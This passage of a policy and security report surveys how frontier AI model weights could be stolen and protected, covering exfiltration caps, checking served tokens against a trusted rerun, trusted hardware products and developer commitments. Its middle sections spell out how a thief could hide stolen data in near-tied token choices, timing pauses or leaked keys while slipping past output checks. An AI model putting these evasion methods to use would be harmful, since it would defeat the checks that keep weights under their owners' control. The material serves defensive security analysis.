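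A public service would use up its yearly cap almost at once. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or roughly 6,700 tokens, so the cap would cover about 5,000 users. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues say in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that inference providers often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres daily. A provider that sent out 200 gigabytes a day would reach the yearly cap in six hours.

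The developer could try to get around this by running 1,000 separate installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. Together they could serve about five million people. But an attacker who compromised all of them could take a different thousandth of the weights from each and have the 4-bit copy in less than two days. A single cap therefore has to cover all the installations that one attacker might compromise together.

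RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about caps. Some thought caps were extremely useful and would hardly limit legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would greatly harm it. The numbers support the first view for internal use and the second for a mass-market service.

A developer could fit more users under the same cap by compressing the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rewrite its answers concisely, then encoded them using a second model's predictions of the text. This reduced the answers to about 3% of their original size. At that rate, the SL4 cap would cover about 170,000 users instead of 5,000, though they would get the shortened answers.

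The same researchers also tested a method that sends only ten bits out of the stronger model's server, but it was a poor substitute for full access to that model. A small model drafted an answer and asked the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about it. Among problems that the stronger model could solve and the small one had got wrong, the small model then solved 23 to 72% on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. Much of this improvement came from the small model's extra reasoning. On a school mathematics test, it solved 19% of such problems when it answered its own questions, compared with 23% with the stronger model's help. On a harder mathematics competition, it solved 11% alone and 7% with help.

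### Checking that the answers are genuine

A service too large for a tight cap can instead try to limit how much hidden data each answer can carry. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues do this by rerunning a sample of requests on a separate, trusted server.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, or seed. A second, trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token. If the first server wrote "large" where the second would write "big", someone may be sending a message. Checking the answer takes less computation than generating it, because the trusted server already has the full text and can examine all its tokens at once.

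Honest servers also sometimes produce different tokens from the same input, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order. This changes the rounding and can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. In the experiments, it left the next token uncertain about 2% of the time, and a thief could hide data in the choice of token at those positions. If two tokens were acceptable at 2% of positions, the output could carry an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if the thief could choose every token freely.

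Using a less idealised measure, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that their check would slow theft of a 30-billion-weight model by a factor of more than 200, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a system with 1 terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

That estimate assumes the thief needs the full terabyte. Brown and colleagues' compression would shorten the theft from 200 days to about two weeks, giving the developer fewer chances to notice. If the chance of discovery were 1% a day, a 200-day theft would succeed 13% of the time and a two-week theft 87% of the time. On the other hand, the estimate assumes the thief can use all the traffic, whereas a real thief might receive only the answers sent to their own accounts.

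The original method scored individual tokens and left developers to decide how many suspicious ones should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class. Against a thief who could not see the seed, this rule missed every attack and raised an alarm on every honest stream of answers.

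The replacement rule keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and falls slightly when there is no such mismatch. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. The chance that the rule ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to set it up. The rule caught every attack by a thief who could not see the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

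A thief who knows the seed can find the near-ties and change tokens only there. With one model, this leaked about 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers without setting off the alarm. At that rate, leaking the 4-bit copy of the 1-terabyte model would take about 66 trillion tokens. A service sending 1,000 gigabytes a day would produce that many in about nine months, while a service under the SL4 cap would need more than 5,000 years. Checking answers is therefore most useful together with a cap, even a loose one.

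Neither measure protects a key. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key can leak in about 8,400 tokens, or seventeen answers of 500 tokens. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from storage could then decrypt all of them. The program can reduce this danger by erasing the data key from memory as soon as it has loaded the weights, before it accepts any requests.

Checking also depends on having a trustworthy record of every prompt, answer and seed, and on keeping secret which samples are checked. If a compromised program writes the record, it can record an innocent answer and send a different one. A separate gateway could keep the record, but it would have to read users' conversations, which weakens the privacy the TEE might otherwise offer them. The trusted server also needs its own copy of the weights, protected at least as well as the first copy.

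A compromised server could also leak data through timing, such as by pausing briefly before sending a token to signal a 1. This neither changes the words nor adds to the data sent. At SL5, RAND wants dedicated hardware on outside connections to add noise and delays. It also wants calculation times that do not depend on the values of the weights.

### What a thief can get without the weights

An outsider with only a user account can sometimes work out part or all of a model. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues recovered all the weights of a simple classifier through its API, the interface other programs use to send it requests. Brown and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of a language model in 2024.

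The final layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every possible token. If the list has 8,000 numbers and there are 100,000 tokens, the sets of scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways, however many sets an attacker collects. The attacker can use this limit to find the length of the list and then recover the layer. Earlier layers are much harder to recover because the steps between them are not simple multiplications. In this example, the final layer has 800 million weights, less than 0.2% of a 500-billion-weight model.

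The attack needs detailed information about the scores, which a developer can withhold. RAND suggests adding a little random noise to the scores if customers need them. A TEE does not help against this attack, because the approved program gives out the scores on purpose.

A thief can copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. Brown and colleagues say the resulting models usually perform much worse than the original. They may still be good enough for some purposes, and the only access the thief needs is an ordinary account.

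A cap does little to prevent this. The 50 gigabytes a year that SL4 would allow for a 1-terabyte model is about 12.5 billion tokens, a large collection of training examples. RAND instead wants developers to look for unusual volumes and patterns of questions across all accounts, and to block requests that seem intended for distillation. For the same reason, Thiergart and colleagues count a protected model's outputs among the assets to guard. To save bandwidth, they propose removing the model's reasoning before answers leave the Weight Enclave, which would also give anyone trying to copy the model less to learn from.

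A thief might also steal the methods used to build the model. RAND calls these methods "algorithmic insights", and its July 2026 report lists 44 ways to steal them. Some important ideas are short enough to leak in a conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop said even the attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They also considered stealing such methods through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

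Someone who steals the weights can run the model immediately, while someone who steals the methods still needs data, skilled engineers and enough computing power to train one. But the methods can also be used in later models. RAND reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who obtained several years of these improvements could therefore use much less computing power in every future training run.

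Trusted hardware protects the methods behind a model only indirectly, by hiding weights that can reveal some of them. For the other methods, RAND's main defence is to divide knowledge among teams so that few people understand the whole. At RAND's second security level, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At the fourth, encryption separates the teams' files, and at the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive teams.

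RAND's experts agreed on the need to divide knowledge and guard against insiders, but disagreed on how far to go. Some with a cybersecurity background doubted that soundproofed rooms and similar physical measures were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states. SL5 also bans remote work on the protected methods, restricts travel and includes on-site living quarters. RAND therefore lets a developer choose separate levels for its weights and its methods, such as SL4 for the weights and SL2 for the methods.

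## Who protects weights this way today, and who has promised to?

Several companies run AI services inside trusted hardware, mostly to protect users' data. Published designs and early software use the same approach to protect a model owner's weights. Anthropic, a frontier developer, said in June 2025 that it was building such a system for its own models, but did not mention keeping weights encrypted during use in its public security goals of October 2026.

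### Products, and whose data they protect

A TEE can hide both the weights and users' data from the host. Which of these a service protects depends on who checks the attestation and what they withhold until it passes. To protect users' data, the user's device checks the server before sending a question, while to protect the weights, the owner's key management service (KMS) checks the server before releasing the decryption key. A company could do only the first. For example, if it loaded the weights into a TEE from an unencrypted disk, the host's administrators could not read users' questions but could still copy the weights.

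Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles cloud requests for Apple Intelligence, already serves consumers at scale, according to *OpenPcc*. Apple publishes its server software images so that outsiders can inspect them. *OpenPcc* compares Apple's service with Google's Private AI Compute, Anthropic's design and three academic systems on seven properties, such as anonymity and deletion of data after each request. None of the seven properties concerns theft of the weights, and Google also presents its service as a way to protect users' data.

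Some privacy measures do little for weights. Deleting each user's data before sending the answer protects it from an intruder who arrives later, but the weights stay loaded for as long as the service runs. An intruder who breaks into one server sees only the questions sent to that server, but may get the whole model. *OpenPcc* criticises Apple and Google because each company both runs its service and vouches for the hardware, so users have to trust it for both. This weakness matters less for weights, because a company guarding its own model has less need for someone independent to vouch for the hardware, unless it is worried about its own insiders.

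Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. In its *Security Model*, Cohere promises that neither it nor the cloud provider can read a customer's questions and answers. The service uses confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. The customer's software encrypts each request with keys that the TEE generates and never shares with Cohere.

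Cohere makes no such promise about the weights. The hardware should stop the host from reading them while the model runs, but Cohere's security model does not describe how they reach the TEE or who holds their key. Cohere also lists attacks that need "deep physical access", such as chip probing, as a remaining risk, but the memory-bus attacks of 2025 and 2026 needed much less physical access.

NVIDIA's reference design, an example for other companies to build on, protects both weights and users' data. NVIDIA wrote it for model owners who ship an encrypted model to hardware someone else operates, such as a customer's data centre. The operator can start and stop the service but cannot read the model, the questions or the answers. The design also keeps all of these out of the logs engineers use to find faults.

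Cloud customers can rent confidential virtual machines and GPUs in confidential mode. These keep the cloud company from seeing anything the customer loads onto them, including weights and users' data. A customer who wants to protect weights still has to supply the encrypted weight file, the audited program and the key management service (KMS).

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for that missing part, the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains that a model's owner uses the manifest to set conditions for decrypting the weights on someone else's hardware. A key broker acts as the KMS and releases the key only after attestation. The owner can withdraw access later, which should stop the customer from loading the model again but does not affect any plaintext copy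 someone has already taken.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an H100 and on Intel and AMD servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public version is a developer preview. Its demonstration uses made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. A developer would have to test the real hardware separately.

Imran Siddique of OPAQUE says that the standard "protects the model from the customer". It should protect the model from a customer's ordinary administrators, but not from a customer who extracts an attestation key with an interposer. OPAQUE refers to the research on such attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

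| Product or design | Status | Protects the owner's weights from the host? | Protects users' data from the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Running | Not its stated purpose | Yes |
| Google Private AI Compute | Running | Not its stated purpose | Yes |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Offered to customers | No stated promise | Yes |
| Rented confidential servers | Running | If the customer adds encryption and a KMS | If the customer sets up the service for it |
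| NVIDIA's reference design | Published design | Yes | Yes |
| OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview | Yes | Not its purpose |

### What the frontier developers have promised

In 2024, OpenAI called for trusted computing on AI accelerators. RAND (2024) listed confidential computing among seven measures AI developers should prioritise. RAND said none of the seven was in wide use, but developers could put all of them in place within a year.

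Anthropic's current commitments are weaker than that. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For itself, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which it introduced with the model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

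Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can either replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

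ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insiders compromised by a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. The controls Anthropic announced for ASL-3 in 2024 included approval from several people before anyone could access the weights, research tools that work without direct access, and fake weights as bait for intruders, but not encryption during use.

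Anthropic also discussed this kind of encryption in June 2025, when it wrote that it was "working on a system" for its own servers based on the small trusted loader it had described. It suggested that the loader might later run only requests that a safety classifier had signed.

In February 2026, Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's research and development. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists this study among several candidates for "moonshot" security projects. In April, the company chose two others: a small mock-up of its work under extreme security, and a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The loader was separate work, so this choice does not show that Anthropic gave up on it.

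Anthropic last updated its security goals in October 2026. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements to its internal systems by July 2027. It added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, because it is building more data centres of its own and can no longer leave all of their security to cloud companies.

Anthropic also plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future", although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Isolation alone would not keep the weights encrypted during use. Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its goals to avoid helping attackers, so its weights may have protections that outsiders do not know about.

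The timing is tight even by Anthropic's own estimate. It thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. That capability is one of the points at which it recommends SL4 for the industry. Anthropic expects to have met most of its current goals by then, but it does not claim that meeting them would amount to SL4.

Nevo examined the public commitments that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made by 2025. DeepMind planned SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 does not require encryption during use. OpenAI's framework covered models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely, but Nevo found no commitment in it to any concrete security measure or benchmark. Both documents are older than Anthropic's policy, so they may not show which company promises the most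 today.

### How secure are the leading developers?

Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in *Security* in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have started on parts of SL4, while others were much further behind. Some weights were still on researchers' own computers, including laptops, a practice RAND rules out at SL2. The estimate was personal because companies do not publish their level.

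The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on December 4, 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The article also describes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company acknowledged that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

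If both estimates are right, the leading companies moved up by less than one level in about a year and a half. The comparison is rough because different people made the estimates and none of them published their method.

A rating near SL3 does not show whether a company encrypts weights during use. SL3 does not require a TEE, so the rating is no reason to think that either company uses one. A developer could also run every model in a TEE and still miss SL3 because too many employees have access.

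Reaching SL3 should not require new technology. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls to counter 31 kinds of attack, adapted from a general catalogue published by NIST, the American standards agency. RAND expects that a developer could put the controls in place within six to 12 months. If so, a company still below SL3 has probably given other work priority.

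Neither company named a level in its reported response. Anthropic said that defending against states would take more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to judge how well the safeguards work. Their findings would be better evidence than anonymous newspaper accounts.

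### The SL5 Task Force and its timetable

The Institute for Security and Technology hosts the SL5 Task Force, which wants American developers to be able to adopt SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It does not ask developers to adopt it now. Its technical groups work on machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff. In May 2025, Thiergart hoped to make the switch possible within three years, which fits the SL5 standard's target of 2028 or 2029.

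Much of the timetable depends on hardware, because developers can rewrite their software but have to wait for new chips. If a chip takes three years to get from design to data centre, a feature needed in 2029 has to be in the design in 2026. The first version of the standard therefore concentrates on buildings, hardware purchases and organisational changes that developers must plan years ahead.

Being able to switch to SL5 does not protect weights until the switch is complete. A state could steal a model during the three to six months the switch takes, or before anyone realised that the model needed SL5. The Institute thinks that, without a change of course, AI development will probably reach the threshold of automated research before developers reach SL5.

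Thiergart also doubted that AI companies could simply copy the practices of secret government programmes. Many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and government clearances take too long. Dividing knowledge as strictly as those programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. Thiergart left open whether a developer could keep running inference at SL5.

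RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that organisations could build SL5 sites for inference today with proven technology. Its design splits the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It also calls for mathematical proofs that the most sensitive components behave as intended.

These sites would have few outside connections, fixed software and tight limits on who may enter. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they would not suit general use. They are still a proposal, and RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping.

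### What governments could do

Nevo wants the American government to lead a national "sprint" of two to three years. The White House would coordinate the defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies.

Two of his proposals concern chips. The government would fund research into confidential computing and protection against physical attacks, at least until prototypes worked in realistic conditions. It would also help companies use anti-tamper technology, some of which it has not yet shared. This could help future TEEs meet RAND's condition on physical attacks.

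For data centres, Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites, then full-scale SL5 facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does with its national laboratories. Intelligence agencies would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with undisclosed flaws, break-ins and deception, because commercial testers cannot imitate a state's best operations.

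Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a given security level, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its security expertise.

Voluntary policies do not cover everything the law already requires. Anthropic, for instance, addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

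### Commercial reasons to adopt it or wait

The clearest commercial reason to protect weights during use is to sell models to customers who insist on running them on their own infrastructure. Help Net Security reports growing demand for this, including from customers who use sovereign clouds, which keep data and computing inside one country. Without technical protection, a developer has only a contract to stop such a customer from copying the weights. A developer that trusts the hardware enough can sell to customers it would otherwise turn down.

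Reassuring users about privacy is another reason to buy confidential servers. A developer that buys them for this has already paid for much of the hardware it needs to protect its weights. Confidential mode also adds little overhead if the developer configures it well.

The other measures at SL4 and SL5 are more burdensome. Rosen says companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and limit employees' access to sensitive information, all of which could slow development.

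Nevo gives two reasons why companies will spend too little on security if left to themselves. The first is that they bear only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a theft by five percentage points. If the theft would cost the company $1 billion and society as a whole $20 billion, the measure saves society an average of $1 billion but saves the company only $50 million, so it is not worth buying for the company.

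His second reason is competition. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not. This argument is strongest for measures that slow research and weaker for the confidential mode, which a company might accept for privacy alone.

Some developers would also need different chips, because some accelerators lack confidential computing. In 2025 Anthropic urged the designers of such chips to add it. A developer that has just filled a data centre with these accelerators may prefer to wait until it next replaces its chips.
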